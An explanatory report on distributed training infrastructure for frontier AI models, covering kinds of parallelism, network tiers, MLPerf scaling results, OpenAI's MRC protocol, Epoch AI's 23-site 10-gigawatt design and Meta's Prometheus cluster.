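# Modular and disaggregated training clusters for frontier AI models

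## How a frontier model is trained across many chips, and three ways to divide the work

A frontier AI model is a neural network, usually a large language model, at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Its behaviour depends on its parameters (or weights), billions or trillions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Developers spread this work over thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They have usually used a uniform cluster, in which identical chips on one fast network work in step on a single training run. Developers now also divide the work between sites, between groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally, and between pools of hardware that do different jobs.

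A single chip has far too little memory to train a frontier model, and would take far too long. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) says that the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model alone take up about 200 gigabytes, and that training often needs four to ten times that. An H100-generation GPU has 80 gigabytes. By the paper's rough estimate, a single GPU would need more than three years to train even a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

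### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of text. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which is how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Chips that have worked on different parts of the batch exchange their gradients and average them. An optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into adjustments, then moves each parameter in a direction that lowers the loss.

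A batch usually contains one to ten million tokens, so each chip processes its share in smaller pieces, adds up the gradients as it goes, and exchanges them with other chips once at the end.

Training is synchronous when every copy of the model waits for all the others at the exchange. This keeps the copies identical, which keeps the learning stable, but one slow chip, called a straggler, slows the entire run. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) points out that if one chip runs 10 per cent slow, so does the whole run.

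### What the chips send one another

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide the work. Several copies of the model process different text, and they only need to exchange gradients, once per update. Much of this exchange adds no extra time because the software can send gradients while the backward pass is still running. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common implementation that groups gradients into 25-megabyte buckets and sends each bucket as soon as it is ready.

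A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers also have to split the model itself. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. Each chip passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the chip that holds the next layers, and gradients travel back in the opposite direction. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer across several chips, which have to combine their partial results before the computation can continue.

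Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to one or a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so each token must travel to the chips holding its experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer.

Avesani and colleagues work through all four on a toy scale, with groups of eight GPUs and a model of 128 million parameters (for the expert case, they assume one expert per token and an even spread of tokens):

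| Kind of parallelism | What travels | How often | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for the whole model, 256 MB | Once per update | High bandwidth; tolerates some delay |
| Pipeline | Activations between neighbouring stages, 50 MB each way | Once forward and once back for each piece of the batch | Good capacity between neighbours |
| Tensor | Activations among all chips that share a layer, 50 MB | Four times per layer | Very high bandwidth and very little delay |
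| Expert | Tokens to and from the experts, about 44 MB sent per chip | Four times per expert layer | Fast links from every chip to every other |

How often the chips exchange data matters more than how much they send each time. In this example, tensor parallelism requires an exchange every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, and the chips can do little else until it finishes.

Real training runs combine several kinds of parallelism. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs in 128 data-parallel groups, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so each group had roughly 128 chips. The run used 43 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity on 8,000 GPUs, with 64 groups, and 41 per cent on 16,000. Meta had kept the batch the same size, which left each group with less work per step. The loss is small for a doubling of the cluster, but slow links can make it much larger.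 Avesani and colleagues ran a data-parallel test on seven GPUs joined by 10-gigabit links and got only 4.69 times the throughput of one GPU. Exchanging gradients took about a quarter of each step. Those links are far slower than any in a frontier cluster, so the test shows how slow links reduce throughput, but not how large the loss is likely to be in a frontier cluster.

### Three levels of network

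Engineers send each kind of traffic over links no longer than it needs. The scale-up network joins chips within a server or rack. On Nvidia's Blackwell systems, it connects up to 72 GPUs at 1,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia describes a typical run in which each rack forms one tensor-parallel group and data parallelism runs across racks.

The scale-out network joins racks within a data centre, over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Patel and colleagues gave its usual speed in 2024 as up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each GPU, and a move to 800 gigabits was under way. Patel and Nishball explain in *100,000 H100 Clusters* (2024) that large clusters consist of "islands" with full-speed links inside and slower links between them. In one Meta design, the links between islands were seven times slower. The usual layout put tensor parallelism inside the server, pipeline parallelism between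 servers on an island, and data parallelism between islands.

Scale-across networks join separate data centres. The term comes from Nvidia, which introduced it with a product to sell, as Techzine's *Nvidia unveils Spectrum-XGS Ethernet for ‘scale-across’ data centers* reported, but the distinction is useful. Distance adds a delay that extra cables cannot remove. Patel and colleagues calculate that light in fibre takes 43.2 milliseconds to make a round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States, not counting delays from equipment. Tensor parallelism requires an exchange every 1.5 milliseconds, so it cannot work between the coasts. Data parallelism can tolerate much more delay because it needs only one exchange per update.

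Data parallelism can also work with less bandwidth between islands than the number of copies would suggest. The chips on each island first add up their gradients, until each chip holds the island's total for one slice of the model. Chips that hold the same slice on different islands then exchange their totals over the slow link, and each island distributes the combined result among its own chips. The slow link therefore carries one set of gradients per island, however many copies the island contains.

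### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

Everything so far describes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict existing text. The data is ready in advance, and every copy of the model does the same kind of work for about the same time, so pre-training suits a uniform cluster very well.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and a grader scores each attempt, called a rollout. The grader may be an answer key, a set of tests or another model. The developer then updates the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

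Producing rollouts is inference, the same work that a finished model does for its users. *Charon* (2026), a paper on simulating training and inference, divides training into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update, and inference into "prefill", in which the model reads the prompt, and "decode", in which it writes an answer token by token. Decoding strains the chip's memory more than its arithmetic units. In a conventional model, the chip must read every parameter from memory for each new token, and for a single user the arithmetic units mostly sit idle. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, calculated that eight H100s writing 20 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model would use less than 5 per cent of their arithmetic capacity. Generating many rollouts at once raises that figure substantially, but training and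 inference still favour different hardware. Rollouts also vary in length, so chips that must finish a round together spend part of it waiting for the longest one.

### Three divisions of 1,000 chips

"Modular" and "disaggregated" have no settled meaning for training clusters. NVIDIA, for instance, writes of "disaggregated inference", which concerns serving models rather than training them. A workable usage is to call a cluster modular when it consists of separate units that may differ in location, chip generation or design, and disaggregated when separate pools of hardware do different jobs within training. Even with these definitions, three ways of dividing the work are easy to confuse: by place, by how often the parts synchronise, and by function.

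Suppose a model of 30 billion parameters is trained on a small uniform cluster of 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. By the rule that training needs four to ten times the memory of the weights, one copy of the model needs 240 to 600 gigabytes. A copy therefore fits on a server of eight chips, and the cluster holds 125 copies. With a batch of four million tokens, each copy processes 32,000 tokens per step. All 125 copies then average their gradients, which take up 60 gigabytes per copy, and start the next step together.

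The 1,000 chips could also be split between two cities, with 600 (75 copies) in one and 400 (50 copies) in the other. The same four million tokens would produce the same average and update as before, but the gradients would have to cross between the cities at every step, and both sites would have to wait for them. Patel and colleagues note that a smaller campus can take a smaller part of the batch, provided that its gradients get correspondingly less weight in the average.

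Dividing by frequency keeps all 1,000 chips in one building but splits them into five groups of 200, with 25 copies of the model in each. The copies within a group still average their results at every step, but the groups combine theirs only every hundredth step. This cuts traffic between groups about a hundredfold, and between those steps a slow chip delays 199 others instead of 999. It also changes the learning procedure, because the groups drift apart before they are combined. Whether the combined model is as good can be determined only by experiment. In DiLoCo, a family of such methods, each group is called a learner.

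Dividing the work by function makes most sense for reinforcement learning. Suppose 700 chips generate rollouts and 300 compute updates. Only the 300 exchange gradients. The 700 send them finished rollouts and receive new parameters. If the 700 do not stop for every new version of the model, the 300 will be training on rollouts from a model that is several updates old, a lag engineers call staleness.

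A training run can combine these divisions freely. For example, five learners could sit in five cities, each with its own pool of chips for rollouts. Any of these divisions can also mix chip generations, regardless of where the chips are or how often they synchronise. One site may have newer chips than another, one learner may run on older chips, and the rollout pool may use a different chip design.

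### GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the single site

In 2012 Google researchers published DistBelief, a system that could train one model on thousands of processor cores without synchronizing them. Google used it in production for search and advertising models. According to Patel and colleagues, the industry returned to synchronous training because newer kinds of model did not learn reliably with asynchronous training, and as of September 2024 every frontier model, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok, was trained synchronously.

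GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the standard example of training on one big cluster. OpenAI did not publish the details, so the numbers come from outside the company. Longport (2023), an investors' news feed, relayed an account of about 25,000 A100 GPUs running for 90 to 100 days, with 8-way tensor and 15-way pipeline parallelism. That would mean 120 chips per copy of the model and about 200 copies, arranged much like the miniature example above. The blog post *A Really Big Computer* (2023) also gives 25,000, but a year later Patel and Nishball wrote of about 20,000. The 25,000 figure is a credible but unconfirmed estimate.

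Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes how the company trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs in several data centres at once. The chips were grouped into "SuperPods" of 4,096. Google split the model within each SuperPod and used data parallelism across SuperPods. It divided the work only by location and kept training synchronous, because it judged its network fast enough. Goodput, the share of elapsed time that goes into useful new steps, rose from 85 per cent to 97 per cent on the largest job, mainly because the system could recover from a failure by copying an intact replica from memory.

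So even in 2023, training did not have to happen at one site, at least for a company with Google's network. The report does not give the distance between the data centres, so it is less clear whether the result would hold over long distances. According to Patel and colleagues, some of Google's sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, are about 15 miles apart, and joining those is far easier than joining sites on opposite coasts. Joining pods by data parallelism soon became ordinary at Google. *Gemma* (2024) reports its use for a model of only 7 billion parameters, on 16 pods of 256 chips each.

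### Four positions and what divides them

Builders of frontier systems now have four options. They can decide that one large, uniform cluster is still best, because it leaves the learning procedure unchanged and keeps the links short. They can join several sites and keep them synchronised, as Google did, when no single site has enough power or space. They can let groups of chips synchronise rarely, accepting some drift in exchange for cheaper links and less waiting. Or they can build separate pools of specialised hardware, because generating rollouts and updating parameters are different jobs. A builder can combine these options, since a single learner or pool may itself be a very large cluster.

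People disagree about which design wastes least when chips fail, differ in speed, or join and leave during training. They also disagree about whether progress still depends on the largest clusters, who would control the compute if it no longer had to be in one place, and how much of it governments could still see.

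## The case for one large, uniform cluster

The best argument for keeping a training run on one large cluster comes from the design of current models. According to MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, all the major new generative models of the past two years use sparse computation, often with a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model its size.

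Saving arithmetic this way adds traffic between chips. Nvidia argues that this traffic now limits training as much as arithmetic does, and that developers therefore need tightly linked systems. Nvidia sells those systems, so its performance claims need outside support, but the mechanism behind its argument is sound and anyone can check it.

### Why expert traffic needs fast links

In every expert layer, each token must travel to its experts' chips and back before it can enter the next layer. This takes four exchanges per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In each exchange, every chip in the group sends to every other at once, so the layer cannot finish until the last message arrives.

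A rough calculation shows how much distance slows these exchanges. A model with 50 expert layers needs 200 exchanges for each piece of the batch. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured one-way delay of about 6.5 microseconds for a tiny message crossing between groups of switches in a training cluster that uses a new network protocol. At that delay, 200 exchanges take 1.3 milliseconds. Light in fibre takes about 21.6 milliseconds to cross the United States one way, so the same 200 exchanges between the coasts would take about 4.3 seconds, not counting the time to transmit the data itself.

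Engineers can hide some of the delay by giving each chip two pieces of the batch, so that it computes on one while the tokens of the other are travelling. NVIDIA used a version of this in its June 2026 MLPerf entries, pairing the forward pass of one piece with the backward pass of another. It reports that almost all the expert traffic then overlapped with computation, and that improvements to the scheme made training 8 per cent faster. Expert traffic can therefore be hidden, but only while the transfer takes less time than the computation it overlaps with, and faster chips shorten that computation. Once the transfers take longer, the chips have to wait, and adding more chips helps little.

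Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a version of its 72-GPU Blackwell rack, gives each GPU 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth within the rack. Any GPU can reach any other in one hop and can read and write its memory directly. Outside the rack, each GPU has 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, an eighteenth as much. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the experts of one model copy inside a rack if they fit.

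NVIDIA reports training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of these GPUs at 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU, against 606 trillion in earlier results on the previous generation, the GB200. The gain does not measure the value of fast links, because the number of GPUs in the rack stayed the same and the software improved between the two results. A more relevant result is that the system kept 98.5 per cent of its speed per GPU when NVIDIA expanded the job from 256 GPUs to 1,024, spread across many racks.

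### Identical chips, one set of software

The case for identical chips is largely that a developer can tune its software once and use the result across the whole cluster. NVIDIA says that six months of such tuning made DeepSeek-V3 training on unchanged GB300 hardware 1.5 times faster with NVIDIA's own software and nearly ten times faster with JAX, an open framework. The JAX gain probably reflects how poorly the first version ran more than how much tuning usually helps.

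Some of the tuning also depends on the chips running at the same speed. For the June entries, Nvidia's engineers divided the layers of DeepSeek-V3 so evenly between pipeline stages that the imbalance fell below 1 per cent, which made the run about 4 per cent faster. They also recorded each training step as a fixed sequence that the GPUs could replay without waiting for instructions from CPUs, because small variations in CPU timing can spread through a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs. If one pipeline stage moves to an older chip, the engineers have to divide the layers again.

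Chips from neighbouring generations differ substantially in speed. In the results collected in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, 2,048 GB200 chips took 7.84 minutes to finish the DeepSeek-V3 test and 2,048 GB300 chips took 5.54. If a synchronous run gave both kinds the same amount of work, the newer chips would be idle for roughly 30 per cent of each step. The developer could give the older chips less work, but would then have to calculate and test the right split for every mixture.

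Synchronous training is also easier to debug, which matters to a developer committing months of chip time. Averaging the gradients at every step gives the same update, apart from rounding, as a single machine would compute from the whole batch. If the loss suddenly rises, the developer can look for bad data, a faulty chip or a poor learning rate, without also having to consider whether copies of the model on different groups of chips have diverged.

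### What large clusters achieved on MLPerf

MLPerf Training measures how fast a system can train a model to a set quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. In version 6.0, published in June 2026, MLCommons added DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in the suite. Entrants run only a small part of its training. The fastest entry that June took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300 chips.

Version 6.1 followed in November. NVIDIA (2026) again had the fastest DeepSeek-V3 time, now with 10,240 GB300 chips. Microsoft Azure ran tests on 10,240 GB200 chips, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. Google entered 8,192 of its Ironwood TPUs, which shows that a tightly linked cluster does not have to come from Nvidia.

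The times below come from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* and IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. Multiplying each time by the number of chips gives the chip time the result used.

| System | Chips | Minutes to target | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 |
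| Google Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,700 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,100 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |

Up to a few thousand chips, adding hardware barely reduces efficiency. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, kept 97 per cent of its efficiency when it grew fourfold, and Google kept 96 per cent, the figure its announcement highlights, when it went from 2,048 chips to 4,096. Google's next doubling, to 8,192 chips, made the run only 1.54 times as fast. The GB300 entries follow the same pattern, with ten times as many chips finishing the job 5.8 times as fast and using 72 per cent more chip time in total.

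Some developers would gladly accept that trade-off. NVIDIA argues that short training times let developers improve models and agents faster, and this holds for any research in which each experiment depends on the last. A team that gets results in nine days can try ten ideas in the time another team needs to try one if its results take ninety days. The gain is smaller when the ideas are independent, because a team can split the cluster into ten parts and test ten ideas at once, with less waste.

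The benchmark probably exaggerates the efficiency loss at large scale. Its training target is fixed, so adding chips leaves each one with less work between exchanges, whereas a real run on a very large cluster can use a larger model and often a larger batch. The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes a large run difficult. The record entry lasted 83 seconds, which is too short to show how well a cluster keeps running through months of broken links and failing chips.

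MLPerf version 6.1 included a reinforcement learning test in which systems trained Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on coding tasks. Hardwareluxx found that adding chips sped up both GB300 and Vera Rubin far less on this test than on DeepSeek-V3. It attributes the difference mainly to the task, which is harder to divide, rather than to the hardware. The MLPerf evidence for the single large cluster is therefore mostly about pre-training.

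### MRC and networks of 100,000 chips

OpenAI is the best source of evidence from long runs, because it trains its models on much larger clusters than any in MLPerf. In May 2026 it published Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a network protocol it developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes the problem MRC addresses. One training step can involve millions of transfers, and a single late transfer can leave GPUs across the cluster idle.

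MRC works with an unusual way of wiring the cluster. A current data-centre switch has 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second. With three layers of these switches, a conventional network can give full bandwidth to 65,536 GPUs, and a larger one needs a fourth layer or some compromise. OpenAI instead splits each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into, for example, eight 100-gigabit connections to eight parallel networks. The same switch then has 512 slower ports. Each switch in the bottom layer connects to 256 GPUs below and 256 switches above, and each switch in the top layer connects to 512 bottom switches. Two layers can therefore connect 512 times 256, or 131,072, GPUs. Araujo and colleagues calculate that the design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network with full bandwidth.

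Older protocols usually send each transfer along one path, so two large transfers can collide on the same link while other links sit idle. MRC spreads the packets of one transfer over hundreds of paths. Each packet carries its destination memory address, so the packets can arrive in any order. When a packet is lost, the sender stops using that path, resends the packet on another, and later tests whether the first path has recovered. This takes microseconds, whereas OpenAI says a conventional network could take seconds or even tens of seconds to stabilize after a failure.

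OpenAI uses MRC on all its largest GB200 systems, including the site it runs with Oracle in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. Araujo and colleagues describe two production pre-training jobs. In one, on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part repeatedly cut four links within a minute. Throughput fell by about a quarter and then recovered without the job stopping. In the other, on 75,000 GPUs, a top-layer switch stopped forwarding data. Throughput dipped briefly while MRC found other paths, and rebooting the switch had no further effect.

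These jobs are stronger evidence than the benchmark results because they were real training runs in which the chips worked in step. The largest job in the paper used 75,000 chips, fewer than the advertised 131,072 that the wiring allows. The jobs also don't show how much of the success is due to MRC. Araujo and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and its suppliers, had no large cluster on which to compare it with the older protocol, so they built small test systems, one of them with 64 GPUs. But the central claim in the case for a single cluster, that tens of thousands of chips can train a frontier model in step, no longer depends on extrapolation.

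### What the argument does not require

Expert traffic needs fast links only between the chips that share one copy of the model, because a token never leaves the copy that is processing it. In its own tests, Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, so a complete copy fits on that many, and a cluster of 10,240 has room for at least 40 copies. The copies exchange only gradients, and Nvidia calls the traffic between its racks "lighter and less frequent". A round trip between the coasts takes 43 milliseconds. That delay would slow training severely if it occurred 200 times per piece of the batch, but it is small when it occurs a few times in an update that lasts several seconds.

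The group can grow, because a larger model needs more chips per copy and developers may spread its experts more widely to make each step faster. In its account of its June entries, NVIDIA discusses expert traffic on the Ethernet between racks, which suggests that a single rack is not always enough. This is a good reason to build large, well-connected halls, but the halls do not all have to be on the same site. Epoch AI, a research institute, has based a design for a multi-site run on this kind of division between copies.

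The argument for identical chips also has limits. Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI supercomputer, contains 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx. That would make it more than fifty times the size of the largest MLPerf entry, and one chip in five would be the older GB200. Hardwareluxx gives no source for these numbers, so they need confirmation. Even if they are right, SpaceX may use each generation for separate training runs, and every run would still be uniform. The mixture would show that a developer building at this scale buys whatever chips are available as the site grows, rather than waiting until it can fill the site with one kind.

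OpenAI has also accepted some variety, though in its network rather than its chips. The cluster that ran its 50,000-GPU job uses switches based on both Nvidia and Broadcom hardware, and Araujo and colleagues have extended MRC's routing to also send data between clusters.

There is a separate dispute over whether developers need clusters this large, but those who build them already have to plan around the electricity supply. OpenAI starts its largest jobs gradually because tens of thousands of chips beginning work at once could destabilise the power grid.

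## The case for joining several sites into one synchronised cluster

Developers join several sites into one cluster because a single site does not have enough electricity, cooling and space. They keep most of the uniform design. Training stays synchronous, each copy of the model stays inside one building, and only gradients travel between buildings.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that electricity has overtaken chips as the main limit on AI data centres. It describes a 150-megawatt cluster at Meta, with 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. When planning the cluster, Meta set each GPU's power limit at 960 watts instead of the maximum 1,200, so that the same supply could support 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000. Each GPU would be slightly slower, but Meta projected that the cluster as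 a whole would do about 11 per cent more work.

Meta had hit the same limit with the previous generation of chips. Converge Digest reports that the company emptied five adjacent working data centres, dug new fibre trenches between them and quadrupled the network's capacity, all to get enough power and cooling for 129,000 H100s.

Larger sites are hard to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra, the largest electric utility in the United States. He said that some places could readily supply one gigawatt, but that five would "take some work".

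### Traffic between eight sites: an illustration

Suppose eight sites train a trillion-parameter model, and each update takes ten seconds. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 2 terabytes. Each site sums the gradients from its own chips, and all eight then need the combined total.

A ring all-reduce is a common way to sum gradients across sites. With eight sites, each divides its gradients into eight pieces and sends one to the next site in the ring, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on. After seven rounds, each site holds the finished total for one piece. The sites then pass these totals around the ring for seven more rounds, until every site has all eight.

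Each site has then sent 14 pieces of a quarter of a terabyte, or 3.5 terabytes. Over a ten-second step, that is 2.8 terabits per second from each site, which is less than four GB300 GPUs can send out of their rack. In general, with N sites, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients. This multiplier is always below 2, so adding sites hardly changes how much each one sends.

Adding sites increases the delay because it adds rounds. Light in fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres one way. If neighbouring sites are 500 kilometres apart, each round takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, and the 14 rounds together take at least 35 milliseconds, or about 0.3 per cent of the step.

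The links need to be faster than 2.8 terabits per second, however, because the sites cannot send during the whole step. The gradients become final only as the last piece of the batch goes through the backward pass. Suppose each copy of the model processes its share of the batch in ten pieces of one second each, and the backward pass takes two-thirds of that second. To finish the exchange before the computation ends, the sites would have to send everything in the last two-thirds of a second, which requires about 42 terabits per second. At 28 terabits per second, the transfer would take a full second, so the chips would wait for about a third of a second and each step would be roughly 3 per cent longer.

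A developer can leave more time for the exchange by putting more tokens in each batch, which lengthens the step. A larger batch also gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, but beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the estimate and waste computation. Adding chips leaves less time for the exchange, because twice as many chips finish the same batch in half the time while the delay in the fibre stays the same.

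### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI applied this reasoning to a training run that would use 10 gigawatts, nearly as much power as all of Nvidia's AI chips installed by the end of 2024 could draw. It chose 23 gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States and imagined a data centre near each one, all linked in a ring.

| Part of the design | Value |
|---|---|
| Sites | 23, with 307 to 779 megawatts each |
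| Length of the fibre ring | 4,800 km |
| Hardware | About 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Batch size | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Computation per step | 4.8 seconds |
| Bandwidth between neighbouring sites | 6 petabits per second in each direction |
| Time to send the gradients | About 190 milliseconds |
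| Delay in the fibre | 24 milliseconds |
| Extra training time | At most 5 days in a 100-day run |
| Cost of the network | $410 million |

The run would use about 100 times as much computation as Grok 4, the largest training run at the time by Epoch AI's estimate. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the model needs about 1.8 million updates, and finishing them in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allowed the exchange of gradients between sites to add no more than 5 per cent, which is roughly a quarter of a second per update, or five days over the whole run. The gradients total about 1.1 petabits, and the sites send them around the ring in both directions at once. At 6 petabits per second, this takes about 220 milliseconds, including the delay. The five-day limit assumes that the sites do not overlap any of the exchange with computation, so the real loss should be smaller.

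Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. It is far more than the trillion-parameter example requires, because Epoch AI's model is 72 times as large and its sites must send their data in about a fiftieth of the time.

Even so, the network is cheap compared with the rest of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates about $290 million for the fibre and its installation and $120 million for the switches, against $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. Its estimate omits the optical transceivers that put each 800-gigabit channel onto the fibre. Each link needs about 7,500 channels with a transceiver at both ends, so the ring needs about 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. The network would then cost several times Epoch AI's figure, but still less than 2 per cent of the cost of the buildings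 and racks.

The batch size is a more serious uncertainty. Epoch AI took its figure from a 2025 paper by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. The design extends that rule to more than sixty times the data used for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens, which does not contradict the rule because the model trained on much less data. But if 63 million were the limit for the 10-gigawatt run, each step would last 270 milliseconds, and an exchange of 220 milliseconds would lengthen training by about 80 per cent unless the sites could overlap it with computation. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the delay in the fibre would add almost 9 per cent.

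However, Epoch AI deliberately chose a hard case. A real developer with 10 gigawatts would probably use much of it to generate rollouts and synthetic training data, which is easier to divide between sites than pre-training.

The power supply is also in doubt. The 23 plants have 10,031 megawatts of spare capacity in total, and the design uses almost all of it. Rock Springs in Maryland, the plant with the most to spare, produces only 2 per cent of what it could in a year because it runs when local demand peaks, which is when the grid and the data centre would need the same power. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. Synchronous training can continue through such cuts, because a site that is short of power can take a smaller part of the batch. Epoch AI doubts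 that the 23 plants could offer so much capacity, and uses them as a rough guide to where power is available.

### Several small sites or one large one

Epoch AI gives several other reasons to prefer smaller sites. A utility that builds lines and power stations for one enormous customer takes a large loss if that customer goes bankrupt, whereas it can more easily find a new buyer for a few hundred megawatts. The highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A developer can also keep expanding a distributed cluster after its original sites are full by linking more data centres to it.

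Large sites can also destabilise the grid, and synchronous training increases this risk. When tens of thousands of chips pause together to exchange gradients, their combined power use drops and then jumps back. Ardestani and colleagues describe how Meta fills these pauses with dummy calculations, which slow training by less than 3 per cent. If the chips were split among synchronised sites on different grids, they would still pause together, but each grid would absorb only part of the swing.

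Splitting a cluster across the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design might shorten the wait for grid connections, but would not avoid the long delays that Epoch AI cites as one argument for the design. Epoch AI points out that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, and that larger loads wait longer, but all 23 of its sites are above 200 megawatts.

Distribution also has drawbacks besides the price of the network. Each long link adds a possible point of failure. The developer needs more complex software for scheduling and saving training progress, permits from several states, and skilled builders in 23 places. A central cluster is also less vulnerable to changes in training methods. It can run any method that works on a distributed cluster, but a method that needs much more communication might work only on a central one. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, says its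 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts, which would give one customer the capacity of Epoch AI's whole cluster at a single site.

Epoch AI concludes that the distributed run is technically feasible but that companies will prefer large single campuses while they can get them. In its summary, it predicts that they will build multi-gigawatt sites before they distribute training. In its closing section, it gives a lower range for single sites, up to about one gigawatt, and expects clusters above 10 gigawatts to combine sites of between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts each. It says little about clusters between one and 10 gigawatts. Because companies can join sites if they need to, Epoch AI considers power shortages at any single location unlikely to slow the growth of training much.

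### Prometheus, a cluster of tents and buildings

Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is the main built example of a cluster spread over many buildings, though its scale is much smaller than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, which tracks the project through satellite images and public filings, estimates that the cluster's computing equipment could draw 471 megawatts in October 2026 and projects 1,022 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028.

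The cluster stretches across a business park and consists of ordinary data centres, halls leased from other companies, and large weatherproof tents. Six buildings were operating by January 2026, one of them owned by the data-centre company QTS. Epoch AI inferred that four tents had also started operating by the end of August, partly because infrared drone video showed warm roof vents. It expects three halls from another company, Vantage, to open between January and July 2027.

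Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* says that the tents cut construction time in half, compared with two to three years for Meta's first five buildings at the site. The exact saving is uncertain because Cleanview says work on five tents began between April and June 2026, but Epoch AI saw tents with finished roofs that January. Faster construction has not solved the power problem. Twelve tents at the northern end looked complete in August 2026 but were still waiting for their gas power plants. Epoch AI expects six of them to start operating in November 2026 and the other six only in July 2028.

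Meta published a technical description of Prometheus in October 2026. According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, the cluster already contains two generations of Nvidia hardware. The older Catalina units link 72 GB200 GPUs across two racks, and the newer Clemente units fit 72 GB300s in a single rack. Meta plans to add Vera Rubin racks under the name San Miguel. The 83,000-GPU cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe uses Catalina units and belongs to a one-gigawatt build-out, so it is probably an early part of Prometheus.

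The size of the finished cluster is less clear. Exame (2026) reports that Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that Meta plans about one million. Ardestani and colleagues' cluster used 150 megawatts for 83,000 GPUs, or 1.8 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. At that rate, a million GPUs would need 1.8 gigawatts. Either Prometheus will use more than the one gigawatt Meta announced, or the one million figure refers to something other than GPUs that use this much power.

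### The network between Meta's buildings

Each building in Prometheus has its own network, and a layer of large switches called Backend Aggregation (BAG) connects these networks. Meta says BAG can provide 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions. Even the lower figure is more than twice the capacity of a link in Epoch AI's design.

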